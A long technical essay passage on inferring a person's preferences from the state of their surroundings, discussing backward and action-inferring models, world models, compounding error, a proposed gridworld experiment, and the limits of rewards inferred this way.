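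The opposite mistake can make Alice look destructive. Suppose the vase was already broken when she moved in. The correct one-step gradient is zero, because the vase stays broken both forward and backward in time. If the model wrongly predicts with probability 0.2 that the vase was intact a moment ago, the gradient becomes +0.1, and Alice seems to have wanted it broken. Replaying the simulated past could miss this error, because careless people do break vases. It would expose a wrongly inferred repair, because the simulated vase would stay broken.

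### Models that infer actions from video

Researchers have made much more progress with action-inferring models, which receive the states before and after an action. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) used one to learn from demonstrations that didn't record actions. The agent first tried actions itself and learned which ones led from one state to another. It then used this to fill in the demonstrator's missing actions and imitated the completed demonstrations.

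Researchers have since applied the idea to large collections of video. The best-known example is VPT (2022), for which Bowen Baker and colleagues trained an action-inferring model on 1,962 hours of Minecraft video with recorded key presses and mouse movements. They then used it to label 70,000 hours of video from the web. Standard Intelligence's dataset of labelled screen recordings is more than 150 times as large, at 11 million hours. *D2E* (2025) trains one model on many desktop games so that it can also label games outside its training data, and *Pixels to Play* (2025) labels public gameplay videos to train a game-playing agent.

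Other systems label ordinary computer use. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) finds clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in screen recordings and estimates when each began and ended. *Watch and Learn* (2025) predicts the type of action between two successive screens, its screen position and any text typed. In robotics, *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns videos of people into videos of a robot doing the same task, then infers the robot's joint movements. The inferred wrist positions are less accurate than those from a separate reconstruction of the person's hand, so the method corrects them and keeps only the inferred finger movements.

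Reported accuracies are often high, but Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) show in *Pixels to Keys* that high accuracy can hide serious failures. If a player presses a key in 1% of frames, a model that never predicts that key is right 99% of the time. They therefore prefer the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the real key presses and most of its predicted presses are real. The model that never predicts the key scores 0. The table combines figures they collected from earlier work with results for their own best model, which they trained separately on the racing game Trackmania and the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077.

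| Setting | Data with recorded actions | Overall result | Result on harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft (VPT) | 1,962 hours | 90.6% of key presses correct | No breakdown by key |
| Games unseen in training (D2E) | 259 hours, plus 1,000 hours with inferred actions | 63% of keyboard input correct in Battlefield 6 | 28% in Ogu and the Secret Forest |
| Screen recordings (VideoAgentTrek) | Not given | F1 of 0.78 | F1 of 0.14 for presses |
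| Trackmania | 25 minutes | 93.8% correct, average F1 of 0.79 | F1 of 0.69 for braking |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | 60 minutes | 91.1% correct, average F1 of 0.62 | F1 of 0.54 for moving right |

Some errors come from actions that leave little or no trace on the screen. In Trackmania, the model failed to detect a player braking in mid-air, where the brakes have no immediate effect. When a car was stuck against a barrier, the model confused reversing to the right with driving forward to the left, because the camera moved independently of the car. In Cyberpunk 2077, it sometimes labelled walking backwards as walking forwards. Other actions have delayed effects, such as picking up an item that matters only minutes later. The model's input is a quarter of a second of video, and extending it to 0.8 seconds did not help.

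Pillai and colleagues also found that their model was only slightly better than one trained to play the game, which predicts the player's next keys without seeing what happens afterwards. Their action-inferring model had F1 scores of 0.92 for driving forward and 0.87 for steering, compared with about 0.9 and 0.8 for a typical game-playing model. Pillai and colleagues suggest that their model may partly have learned what players usually do instead of what the frames show, although this needs further testing.

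The same tendency would be a serious fault in an observer of Alice's room, because an observer that fills every gap with typical behaviour will infer typical preferences, however unusual Alice is. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) describes a related bias in methods that imitate without recorded actions. When several actions could explain the same transition, training tends to favour one of them, which skews the imitator's behaviour.

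Some methods learn without recorded actions by inferring *latent actions*, which are codes that a network learns for the changes between video frames. LAPO, by Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang (2024), trains two networks together on 8 million frames from simple video games. One compresses the difference between two frames into a code, and the other predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Genie, by Jake Bruce and colleagues (2024), applies the approach to 30,000 hours of video. A small set of labelled examples can later link the codes to real actions. Pillai and colleagues point out that this approach can reproduce the behaviour in the videos without recovering the keys the players pressed. Latent actions also don't help with a single snapshot, because the network needs both frames to produce a code.

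### Why seeing both states makes the task easier

*Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) gives two reasons for the success of action-inferring models: they see frames from before and after the action, and actions have far fewer dimensions than video. In the Trackmania experiments, the five keys have 32 possible combinations, while a model that predicts the previous frame has to produce 786,432 numbers at the resolution Pillai and colleagues used. Action-inferring models therefore need relatively little labelled data.

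The product rule of probability shows what their success leaves unsolved. The inverse policy and the inverse environment dynamics model together give the probability of an earlier state and action. The same quantity also splits up another way:

$$p(s_t, a_t \mid s_{t+1}) = p(s_t \mid s_{t+1})\; p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The last factor is an action-inferring model. An observer could use one instead of an inverse policy, but would first need to predict the earlier state from the present one without knowing the action. That prediction accounts for all the lost information and most of the compounding error. Deep RLSP's gradient also counts only the features of states, so an observer that has the earlier states hardly needs the actions. Today's action-inferring models therefore solve the part of the problem that matters least for estimating the reward.

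A similar difficulty arises when systems choose actions rather than infer the past. Some systems choose an action by predicting a future state and then inferring which action would lead there. *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing the future state can greatly reduce the variance of the predicted action, but that predicting that state introduces errors of its own. An observer who used a guessed past state to infer a past action would face the same trade-off.

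Action-inferring models could still help check simulated pasts where no simulator is available. The observer could give the model each predicted earlier state and the state that followed, then compare the action it infers with the one in the rollout. The models may be sensitive enough for this, since in one Minecraft example from *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, retouching only the cracks in a tree trunk changed the inferred action. But the same sensitivity would cause false alarms if harmless flaws in a simulated image also changed the inferred action.

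### Generative models that produce earlier states

Few recent generative models output the past, but *Retrodictive Forecasting* (Damour, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to reconstruct 32 past values of a series from the 16 values that follow. Damour then forecasts by searching for the future that would best explain the values already observed. On hourly records of sunlight over the North Sea, this reduced the forecasting error by 17.7% compared with a simple forward network. The result shows that a learned backward model can contain useful information. But each series has only one variable and no agent, and the scores measure the forecasts, not the reconstructed pasts, so they are very indirect evidence about simulating a person's past.

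Damour also describes a test that could be useful before training an inverse model. It compares short stretches of a series with the same stretches in reverse order and checks whether they differ statistically. In a stationary process with no such difference, the probability of moving from one state to another is the same forward and backward in time, so a forward model of the agent and its surroundings could also serve as the backward model. An agent that wanders at random around a ring of cells meets this condition, but Alice's room does not because broken vases never mend.

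A more ambitious experiment would be to train one of the large video generators of 2026 on reversed recordings, which would need no action labels, and ask it to continue backwards from a photograph of a room. The pasts it generated would probably look convincing for at least a few seconds, but making them look convincing is much easier than getting their probabilities right. Those probabilities would reflect the people in the recordings. If most people leave their vases alone, the generator would give the same past, in which nobody touches the vase, to a house where that is always true and to one where Alice picks the vase up off the floor every evening.

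## Whether model-based reinforcement learning methods transfer

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues hoped that progress in model-based reinforcement learning would let them run Deep RLSP using only learned dynamics models. Their two attempts to do this had failed. In one, they trained a recurrent latent model, which compresses observations into a short list of numbers, keeps a memory of earlier observations, and predicts how the numbers will change. They found existing models of this kind too brittle to learn good dynamics reliably. In the other, they trained an ordinary forward model on the initial recorded runs. In both attempts, Deep RLSP found a reward and a policy that worked in the learned model but not in the actual environment.

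They reported no scores, and latent models have improved a lot since, so these failures are weak evidence about what a 2026 model could do. But the failures are consistent with a weakness in the method. Deep RLSP stops changing the reward when its backward and forward rollouts match, and they can match perfectly when the models that produce them share an error.

Suppose a toy car loses 10% of its speed at each step unless its driver accelerates, and the driver has been holding it at 5 metres per second. Over two steps, the speeds in the true past are 5, 5 and 5, which add up to 15. A driver who doesn't care about speed would let the car coast at 5, 4.5 and 4.05, which add up to 13.55. The difference of 1.45 correctly raises the weight on speed. If neither learned model captures the friction, the car coasts at a steady 5 in both directions, both totals are 15, and the gradient is zero. On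 a real floor, the resulting policy lets the car roll to a stop. Running the forward half in an accurate simulator would have exposed the error.

### How reinforcement learning uses backward models

Backward models have an established use in reinforcement learning. An agent that finds a reward has to work out which earlier states lead to it, and a backward model can suggest them. The agent then raises its estimate of those states' *value*, the total reward it can expect from them.

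*Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the agent knows the goal from the start. The method generates imagined steps backwards from the goal and adds them to the agent's training data. In grids from 5×5 to 20×20, with a reward only in the far corner, it generated ten steps at a time. Its advantage over the same learning algorithm without backward steps grew with grid size. The method also helped in the Towers of Hanoi, although its performance degraded with three discs, perhaps because of overfitting.

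Other methods start from states that the agent has found to be valuable. In *Recall Traces*, Goyal and colleagues train the agent to imitate imagined paths into these states. *Backward Imitation and Forward Reinforcement Learning via Bi-directional Model Rollouts* (Pan and Lin, 2022) also treats backward rollouts as expert demonstrations, then uses forward rollouts from valuable states for ordinary reinforcement learning. Because valuable states are rare, Pan and Lin train a generator to produce more of them.

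*Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* feeds both forward and backward rollouts into the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In simulated locomotion tasks, its method, BMPO, learned faster and reached higher scores than earlier methods that used only a forward model. Removing either the forward or the backward model made BMPO clearly worse.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that backward models can make learning more sample-efficient by generating reverse data. Backward models are also useful when the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. Followed forward in time, a backward rollout from a recorded state always ends at that state, whereas a forward rollout can reach states about which the agent has no data.

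All of these methods look for paths that could lead to a good state. Any path that works is useful to the agent, even if nobody has ever taken it. But an observer in Alice's room needs to find the paths she probably took.

### Why errors do little harm in value learning

Chelu and colleagues argue that model errors do less harm in backward planning than in forward planning. When a forward model wrongly predicts what follows a real state, the agent updates that state's value using an imaginary outcome. But if a backward model predicts an earlier state that cannot exist, the agent gives a wrong value to a state it will never visit.

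Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, tested this idea in BorderWorld, a 42×42 grid surrounded by a ring of unreachable cells. They deliberately gave the agent a faulty model that predicts moves into the ring, and they set all the initial values high, which made the unreachable cells look attractive. They compared four ways of learning from imagined steps, combining forward or backward models with one-step or multistep updates. Three of these can update a real state towards the value of an imagined one, and agents using them got stuck near the border, pursuing rewards that did not exist.

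The fourth method, which uses a backward model with multi-step updates, avoided this problem. However many steps back it simulates, it adds up the predicted rewards along the path and always updates towards the value of the real state at the end. It also did best on three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 recorded steps. On two of them, Catcher and Puddleworld, the other three methods did worse than an agent that did no planning.

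The protection is incomplete even here, because a neural network that learns a new value for an impossible state may also change its values for similar real states. Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to be a minor problem if the network is large enough to fit the impossible states separately. But when they kept updating the models during learning, some of the backward methods did much worse than before.

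Real experience also helps protect a reinforcement learning agent from its model's errors. In *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, even imagined paths through undiscovered walls are useful, because they draw the agent towards the goal until it hits a wall, and the model then learns from the collision. An observer can't check an imagined past this way, because it can't go back and watch Alice.

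### Why reward inference lacks this protection

Deep RLSP uses the features of every imagined state to compute the gradient and starts the forward simulation from the earliest one. An impossible state therefore affects the result through its features and, if it is the earliest, through the simulation as well.

Suppose a simulated cheetah has been standing still with its body 0.6 metres above the ground, and the current policy also stands still. Over three states, the backward and forward heights each total 1.8, so the gradient for height should be zero. Now suppose the inverse environment dynamics model makes the body 5 centimetres lower at each step back. The backward heights are then 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, which total 1.65, and in the earliest state the feet are 10 centimetres below the floor. A physics simulator pushes overlapping objects apart, so the forward run from that state might throw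 the cheetah upwards, with heights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which total 2.1. Subtracting the forward total from the backward total gives a gradient of −0.45, which wrongly suggests a preference against height. In value learning, the same error would give a wrong value to a state with the feet under the floor, but that value would never be used because the cheetah would never reach that state.

Impossible states are easy to detect with a simulator, but errors in the probabilities of possible states are harder to notice and can reverse the conclusion.

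If Alice's basket now holds two apples, then one step ago either it held one and she picked another, or it held two and she did something else. An indifferent agent would pick an apple half the time.

| Apples one step ago | Backward count | Average forward count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Two | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | −0.5 |

If there is a 90% chance that the basket held one apple, the correct gradient is +0.4, which suggests that Alice likes picking apples. A backward model that assigns this past only a 10% chance produces a gradient of −0.4, which suggests that she avoids picking them. Both pasts are possible and could look equally realistic. A value learner could safely use either past, because both can lead to a basket with two apples.

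Situations that favour backward planning are also among the worst for reconstructing the past. Chelu and colleagues compared forward and backward planning in layered networks of states. Backward planning did better when 500 states led to 50 and then to 5, because each discovery improved the values of many earlier states. Forward planning did better when 5 states led to 50 and then to 500. In the first network, each final state has on average at least 100 possible starting points. A value learner can benefit from updating all of them, but an observer reconstructing the past has to know how probable each one was.

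Success with backward planning is therefore weak evidence that backward models are accurate enough for reward inference. The components of these methods could still be useful, but reward inference requires them to meet a stricter standard of accuracy.

### Latent states and the risk of losing the vase

With a latent model, the observer would not have to predict every pixel of an earlier image. Recurrent models can also combine several observations to infer things that no single image shows, such as speed. But with only one photograph of Alice's room, a recurrent model has no earlier observations to combine.

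A latent model may also discard the evidence the observer needs. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explains that when a system learns the encoder and the dynamics together, the encoder determines what the dynamics model has to predict. Training can therefore reduce the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. If a bump breaks the vase half the time, a representation that includes the vase adds at least one bit of prediction error per bump, which training can avoid by leaving the vase out.

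In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system can prevent this by requiring the latent state to predict the reward. If the reward depends on the vase, the latent state has to include the vase. The observer can't impose that requirement because it doesn't yet know the reward.

Some models are trained only to predict rewards, not observations, an approach made popular by the game-playing system MuZero. An observer could try the same thing with features in place of rewards, but Jiang shows that when outcomes are random, a wrong model can have a lower training loss than the true one. In his example, the agent lands in state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, while in C the rewards are reversed. In the wrong model, the agent always lands in a state B where both actions give 0.5. The wrong model's average squared error is 0.25 and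 the true model's is 0.5, because the state sampled from the true model often differs from the one the agent was in.

Another solution is to freeze the encoder before training the dynamics. DINO-WM, one of the world models that *Σ-LeWM* discusses, does this with a pretrained image encoder, so training the dynamics can't remove information about the vase from the representation. The encoder still has to represent the vase clearly enough to begin with.

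### A 2026 world model trained backwards

Of the recent world models, Σ-LeWM comes closest to including an inverse environment dynamics model. It extends LeWorldModel (LeWM), also from 2026, which learns to predict latent states without reconstructing images. Σ-LeWM uses its backward and action-inferring objectives only as training signals, but it succeeded 74.9% of the time on a demanding gear-assembly task, compared with 10.9% for LeWM.

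The backward objective is *contrastive*. Given an action and the state that followed, the model learns to score the true earlier state above the other states in a batch of 128. It therefore learns to recognise an earlier state, which is easier than generating one. It also makes the comparison in a representation that no other part of the system uses. *Σ-LeWM* reports results for a version that compares the backward prediction directly with the latent state, which is closer to what an observer would need. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in five simulated control tasks.

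| Task | LeWM | Backward prediction matched to the latent state | Σ-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 90.0 | 81.7 | 94.5 |
| TwoRoom | 90.9 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Reacher | 86.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Cube | 66.5 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| Scene | 57.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The direct version had a lower average than the full system on every task, though some of the gaps are within the noise. It also scored below LeWM on three tasks. These scores measure forward planning, not the accuracy of either version's backward predictions. Still, they suggest that a representation designed for control may need different training from one designed for simulating the past.

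*Σ-LeWM* also tests how well a weighted sum of the latent numbers can recover physical quantities. This test bears more directly on preferences because a linear reward is also a weighted sum of features, so the reward can't express a quantity that the test can't recover. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for the position of the robot's hand rose from 0.84 with LeWM to nearly 1.00 with Σ-LeWM, while the score for the block's position on the table fell from 0.93 to 0.85. The block probably matters more to an observer, because people usually care more about where their things are than about where their hands were.

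An observer with a large collection of recorded states could still use the contrastive scorer to identify which of them most plausibly came before the present one. Every candidate would be a recorded state, so none would put the cheetah's feet below the floor. But the scorer could not identify a past state that was missing from the collection, and its scores would still reflect how the agents in the training data tended to behave.

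### Ensembles and uncertainty

Each network in BMPO's backward model starts with different parameters and learns from a different sample of the data. Disagreement between the networks' predictions indicates a lack of training data.

An ensemble of networks would help with Deep RLSP's pendulum, where the random runs contained hardly any balanced poles. The networks' predictions of what came before a balanced pole would probably have differed, and the observer could have stopped the rollout there or collected more data. An ensemble might also make the policy less likely to exploit one model's mistakes.

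But networks trained on the same agent's behaviour can agree on the wrong probabilities. In the apple example, if the data come from an agent that rarely picks apples, every network may confidently predict that the basket already held two apples.

Discarding uncertain rollouts could make the inference worse. Suppose the networks agree about pasts in which nothing happened, because those are common in the data, but disagree about pasts in which Alice built a house of cards. An observer that kept only the rollouts on which the networks agreed would conclude that the house of cards had always been there and that Alice had no particular interest in it.

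### Short rollouts and how errors grow

Many forward methods avoid compounding error by keeping rollouts short. Luo and colleagues explain that the error in a policy's estimated value can grow with the square of the horizon, which is why some studies use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. These short rollouts can together cover a long task because they start from thousands of recorded states. An observer has only one observed state to start from, so a ten-step rollout would reach only ten steps into the past. With occasional photographs of the room, the observer could start a short rollout from each one.

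BMPO reduces the longest chain of predictions by starting in the middle. With $k_1$ backward steps and $k_2$ forward steps from the same real state, the part of its theoretical error bound that comes from the models is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\max(k_1,k_2)\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_m$ is the error of one prediction. A forward model covering the same distance alone would have $k_1+k_2$ in place of the maximum, so predicting five steps each way halves this part of the bound compared with predicting ten steps forward. In measurements from two environments, predicting both ways from the middle of a real trajectory also gave a smaller average error than predicting the whole trajectory from its start.

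This does not show that backward predictions are as accurate as forward ones, because the bound assumes that the two models have about the same error. In *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, the backward model for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was so much less accurate than the forward model that the experimenters changed the rollout lengths.

Deep RLSP can't benefit from starting in the middle, because the only state it observes is the last one. Covering ten steps of the past takes ten backward predictions in a row. If the forward model is also learned, the forward run adds another ten, starting from the least reliable state of the backward rollout. The resulting chain of twenty predictions may be part of why learned forward models failed in 2021. An observer with a photograph from this morning could run one model forwards from it and another backwards from the present,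 and look for pairs of rollouts that meet.

Jiang offers a more optimistic view of compounding error. In theory, a model's errors accumulate only in proportion to the horizon, relative to the largest possible total reward, and no method that learns from single steps can generally do better. This applies to models that predict accurate probabilities. The same reasoning works backwards. Suppose that at every backward step the model misplaces at most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability, and that a feature always lies between 0 and 1. If the forward runs use an accurate simulator, the error in the gradient for that feature is at most

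$$\frac{\epsilon\,T(3T-1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 1.45 for ten steps and 13.35 for thirty. It grows quadratically because the sum of features covers more states, each less certain than the one after it.

Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model does not meet the condition. It predicts a single state, which is almost never exactly right, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 even when the prediction is very near the truth. Jiang points out that small errors in such predictions do little harm if the quantity of interest changes smoothly. Total speed usually changes only a little when a joint angle is slightly wrong, but a small error in the position of Alice's elbow can change whether the vase is broken.

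A backward model's probabilities have to be accurate for Alice's habits, not just for those of the agent in the training data.

### Predicting a whole past at once

A *multi-step model* predicts several states together, so it doesn't use its own predictions as inputs within that stretch. But Luo and colleagues note that the relationship between distant states can be much more complex, which may make each prediction less accurate.

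*Diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a sample by gradually refining it, could generate a complete backward rollout. They can represent several pasts without averaging them, and can keep a whole sequence consistent. If Alice pulled a drawer open and then pushed it shut, all the states in between could be consistent with each other. This would improve on Deep RLSP's plain network, especially in rooms where many pasts lead to the same present.

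A better generator would still reproduce the habits in its training data. Whenever the estimate of Alice's reward changes, the correct distribution over pasts changes too. Retraining a large diffusion model after every update would be very expensive. The alternative is to keep the generator fixed and give each past a weight:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(s_{-T})}{p_D(s_{-T})}\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

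Here $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the training data, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy for the current reward estimate, and the first fraction corrects for different starting places. The transition function cancels because both policies act in the same environment.

These weights are exact in principle but soon become unusable. Suppose the training agent chose between two actions at random, while the current policy prefers one of them 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. Over ten steps, a few pasts would carry nearly all the weight, and 200 samples would be about as informative as one or two equally weighted ones. Jiang describes the same exponential problem in methods that evaluate one policy with another policy's data. Reweighting is therefore practical only when the two policies are similar, so the generator would need occasional retraining as the reward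 estimate changes.

It may be possible to avoid generating the past at all. Chelu and colleagues describe *planner-aware* models, which learn only what the planner will use. Deep RLSP uses a past only to calculate a difference in feature counts, so a network could learn to predict that difference directly:

1. Choose a starting state and run the current policy forwards for $T$ steps, recording the feature counts and the final state.
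2. Run the policy again from the same start and record the new feature counts.
3. Train the network to predict the first counts minus the second from the final state of the first run.

The network's output for the observed state then estimates the gradient. For the one-step vase with an indifferent Alice, the runs that end with an intact vase have a first count of 0 and an average second count of 0.5, which gives the correct gradient of −0.5. Squared error is suitable because the gradient is an average over pasts. The network also never has to generate an impossible state.

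This idea is untested, and it needs a simulator, realistic starting states, and enough runs that end near the observed state. Rejection sampling fails on the last condition, but a network can interpolate between nearby final states. The idea would still not work for a house of cards if the current policy never built anything similar.

### Large pretrained world models

Large world models could supply much of the general knowledge that Deep RLSP had to learn from random runs. They can learn from videos of many homes and from robots' recorded actions. Zhu describes how a policy, a forward model and an action-inferring model can all be derived from one joint distribution over actions and observations. Deep RLSP's two inverse models can be derived from the same distribution, so a system trained to fill in any missing part of a sequence could in principle produce them.

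Such a system would probably have learned that vases break, that drawers stay where people leave them, and that apples in a basket came from somewhere. It could also supply features without anyone writing them by hand. But like a video generator trained on reversed recordings, it would reflect people in general, so the observer would need to condition it on what Alice might want. Zhu describes policies that take a task as an input, and an observer could use one to simulate both a person who wants to protect the vase and a person who doesn't care about it.

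This would work only if changing the described preference changed the simulated behaviour by the right amount. A model might depict a "careful" person as someone who stares at the vase all day, and an "indifferent" one as someone who smashes it at once. The observed room would then be treated as far stronger evidence of care than it is. If a pretrained model generated the forward runs, they could also contain the same errors as the backward rollouts, particularly if the same network produced both, as with the frictionless car.

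### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most informative test would start in a world small enough to solve exactly. The experimenters could show the learned models the batteries gridworld, where the observer must infer that Alice used a battery to keep the train running, only as images. RLSP can calculate the correct gradient and the exact probability of every past in this world, so the experimenters could measure the learned models' errors. They would then combine different sources of pasts with different forward runs.

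| Source of the simulated pasts | Where the forward runs take place | What the result would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | True environment | The best possible result |
| A plain network like Deep RLSP's | True environment | The 2021 starting point |
| A current generative model | True environment | Any gain from better backward models |
| Exact probabilities | A current world model | Harm from learned forward dynamics |
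| A current generative model | The same world model | Harm from errors that both directions share |

The experimenters should repeat each combination with horizons of 10, 30 and 100 steps and at least ten random seeds. They should also train each backward model separately on data from random behaviour, the current policy, and an agent with Alice's true reward. A real observer could not obtain the third dataset, but it would show how much of the error comes from training on behaviour unlike Alice's.

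Prediction error alone would be a poor measure of success. The experimenters should also compare each gradient with the exact one, feature by feature, and count how often the sign is wrong. They should then train new policies from scratch on the inferred rewards and score them in both the world model and the true environment, since the failure of the 2021 attempts appeared as a difference between these two scores.

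If the current generative model came close to the exact result at 30 steps, where the plain network failed, the hope expressed in 2021 would be justified for backward models. If its predictions improved but its gradients did not, better architecture would not be the solution. If only data from an agent like Alice brought the results close to the exact one, the main obstacle would be that the observer needs to know her habits before it can infer what she wants. If exact pasts combined with a learned world model still produced policies that failed in the true environment, forward dynamics would remain a separate obstacle. Whatever held up in this test would then need a second test with continuous physics, where there is no exact answer for comparison but the experimenters can still record the true past.

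## Judging and using the inferred preferences

Even if the observer's inverse models were perfect, so that its simulated pasts had exactly the right probabilities, it would know what Alice had probably done but not why. RLSP infers her preferences from her actions by assuming that she noticed everything in the room, understood the effects of her actions, acted alone, had finished her plans when the observer arrived, and wanted the same things throughout. If any of these assumptions is false, the observer can misjudge her preferences even when it has correctly inferred what she did.

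### Correct pasts, wrong preferences

An observer with a correct dynamics model knows that dust settles by itself, so it won't infer that Alice put the dust on her vase. But it knows that she could have wiped the vase on any of the past ten days and never did. If wiping is one of two things she might do each day, a Boltzmann-rational Alice who is indifferent to dust would leave the vase unwiped for all ten days in only 1 of 1,024 cases. An Alice who likes dust, and so avoids wiping 90% of the time, would do so in 35% of cases. The evidence therefore favors liking dust over indifference by about 360 to 1, although she may never have noticed the dust.

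Alice may also misunderstand what her actions do. Suppose she waters a cactus every day because she believes it needs the water, and the cactus dies. An observer that correctly infers that she watered it daily, and knows that this kills cacti, will conclude that she wanted the cactus dead. *Data for IRL*, an essay on learning human values, warns that it is hard and maybe impossible for IRL to distinguish such mistakes from what a person actually wants.

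One remedy is to first learn what the person believes about the dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this by observing someone do tasks with known goals and looking for the dynamics under which their actions would make sense, then using those dynamics to infer an unknown goal. In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed when it assumed the person knew the true dynamics, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. When 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learned beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. An observer with a single snapshot can't use this method directly, because it hasn't seen Alice do anything with a known goal.

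RLSP's equations give no value to anything that happens after the observer arrives, so the observer can mistake preparation for a preference. Suppose it arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. It can't treat the boxes as a step towards the move, so it infers that Alice likes boxes. A robot acting on this might repack her belongings in the new house. Shah has called this finite horizon a mistake, which the team took over from maximum causal entropy IRL and noticed too late to redo the work. Letting Alice plan further ahead would help only if the observer's model also included the move.

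A state can also reflect a lack of time. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a tidy room is worth 2 to him and the hour it takes to tidy it is worth 5. An observer whose features include his free time can correctly infer that he values a tidy room less than an hour of free time, but one whose features leave it out will infer that he likes the mess. Even the correct inference is a poor guide for a robot, because Bob may give up nothing by having the robot tidy.

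Bob might also be forgetful, and behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Shah told AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI risk research, that learning both without extra information produces a more or less arbitrary planner and reward that together reproduce the behaviour. In his experiments, optimising such a reward earned about zero true reward on average. *Supervised Reward Inference* doesn't assume a model of human error because it trains on behaviour whose rewards are already known, but someone has to collect that behaviour first.

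People value some things that they did nothing to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which would be there whatever anyone wanted, so RLSP would find no evidence that people need it. They consider this a minor limitation for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. By-products could be even more misleading. People have added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so an observer might infer that they wanted more of it there.

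When several people share a home, its state may match nobody's wishes. If Alice likes 18 degrees, Bob likes 24 and they compromise on 21, a model that assumes one occupant will infer that this person likes 21. When Bob goes away for a month, a robot that relies on this model will keep the house three degrees too warm for Alice. Lindner and Shah's 2021 list of open questions includes how to learn from a state that several people have shaped, and the Deep RLSP paper suggests that this will probably need new algorithms.

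Preferences also change. A freezer full of meat shows what Alice wanted when she filled it, but if she became a vegetarian last week, inferring that she still wants meat would be an error. Assuming a longer horizon strengthens the evidence about the vase, but it would make this error worse by including more of the time before she changed her mind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns, but they keep its reward fixed.

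### Combining the inferred reward with an instruction

The inferred reward tends to be highest in the observed state, which Shah calls a "status quo bias". This bias suits a robot that needs to avoid doing damage, but people usually instruct robots because they want something to change. If Alice asks a robot to clean a messy room, the reward inferred from the room will work against her request.

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues simply added the two rewards:

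$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the weights that express the instruction, and $\lambda$ sets how much the instruction counts. The range of suitable values can be narrow. Suppose the instructed reward is 1 for each shirt the robot picks up, while the inferred reward is 0.5 for each shirt on the floor and 2 for an intact vase. Suppose also that knocking over the vase would save enough time to pick up one more shirt. The robot will pick up shirts only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, and spare the vase only if $\lambda$ is below 2.5. If the inferred value of the vase were 0.1, $\lambda$ would have to be between 0.5 and 0.6. Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ in worlds where they could measure the true reward, which nobody can do in a real house.

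Their alternative was to use the instruction as a prior. They centred the Gaussian prior on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of zero, ran RLSP, and used the result directly as the final reward. Suppose Alice had one chance either to drop a shirt or to put it away, and the observer finds it on the floor. The instruction gives shirts on the floor a weight of −1. The table shows the final weight under each method.

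| Standard deviation of the prior | Additive method, λ = 1 | Prior-based method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 3 | +0.56 | +1.16 |

A wider prior gives the evidence from the room more influence, and at a width of 3 both methods infer the opposite of the instruction. The prior-based method moves further from the instruction because a shirt on the floor is more surprising under a prior that Alice probably dislikes it there.

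Shah and colleagues compared the methods in 2019 by varying the standard deviation in the vase, train and batteries worlds. The two performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive method was slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the instruction and the inferred reward use different features. The prior-based method starts from a doubtful assumption, though it may look more principled. Centring the prior on the instruction assumes that Alice was already pursuing the same goal, but she probably gave the instruction because she wanted something different from what she had.

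A more promising idea is to split Alice's reward into her task, such as walking to the black door, and the *frame*, meaning whatever she wants to stay as it is. The robot would then add only the frame to its instruction. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest learning the frame from many people, since their tasks differ but most want their vases intact. They left this to future work.

The instruction may itself be flawed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Shah has suggested using the resulting distribution over rewards as the prior for RLSP. This is difficult because inverse reward design needs training environments separate from the real world, while RLSP needs an environment where people have been living.

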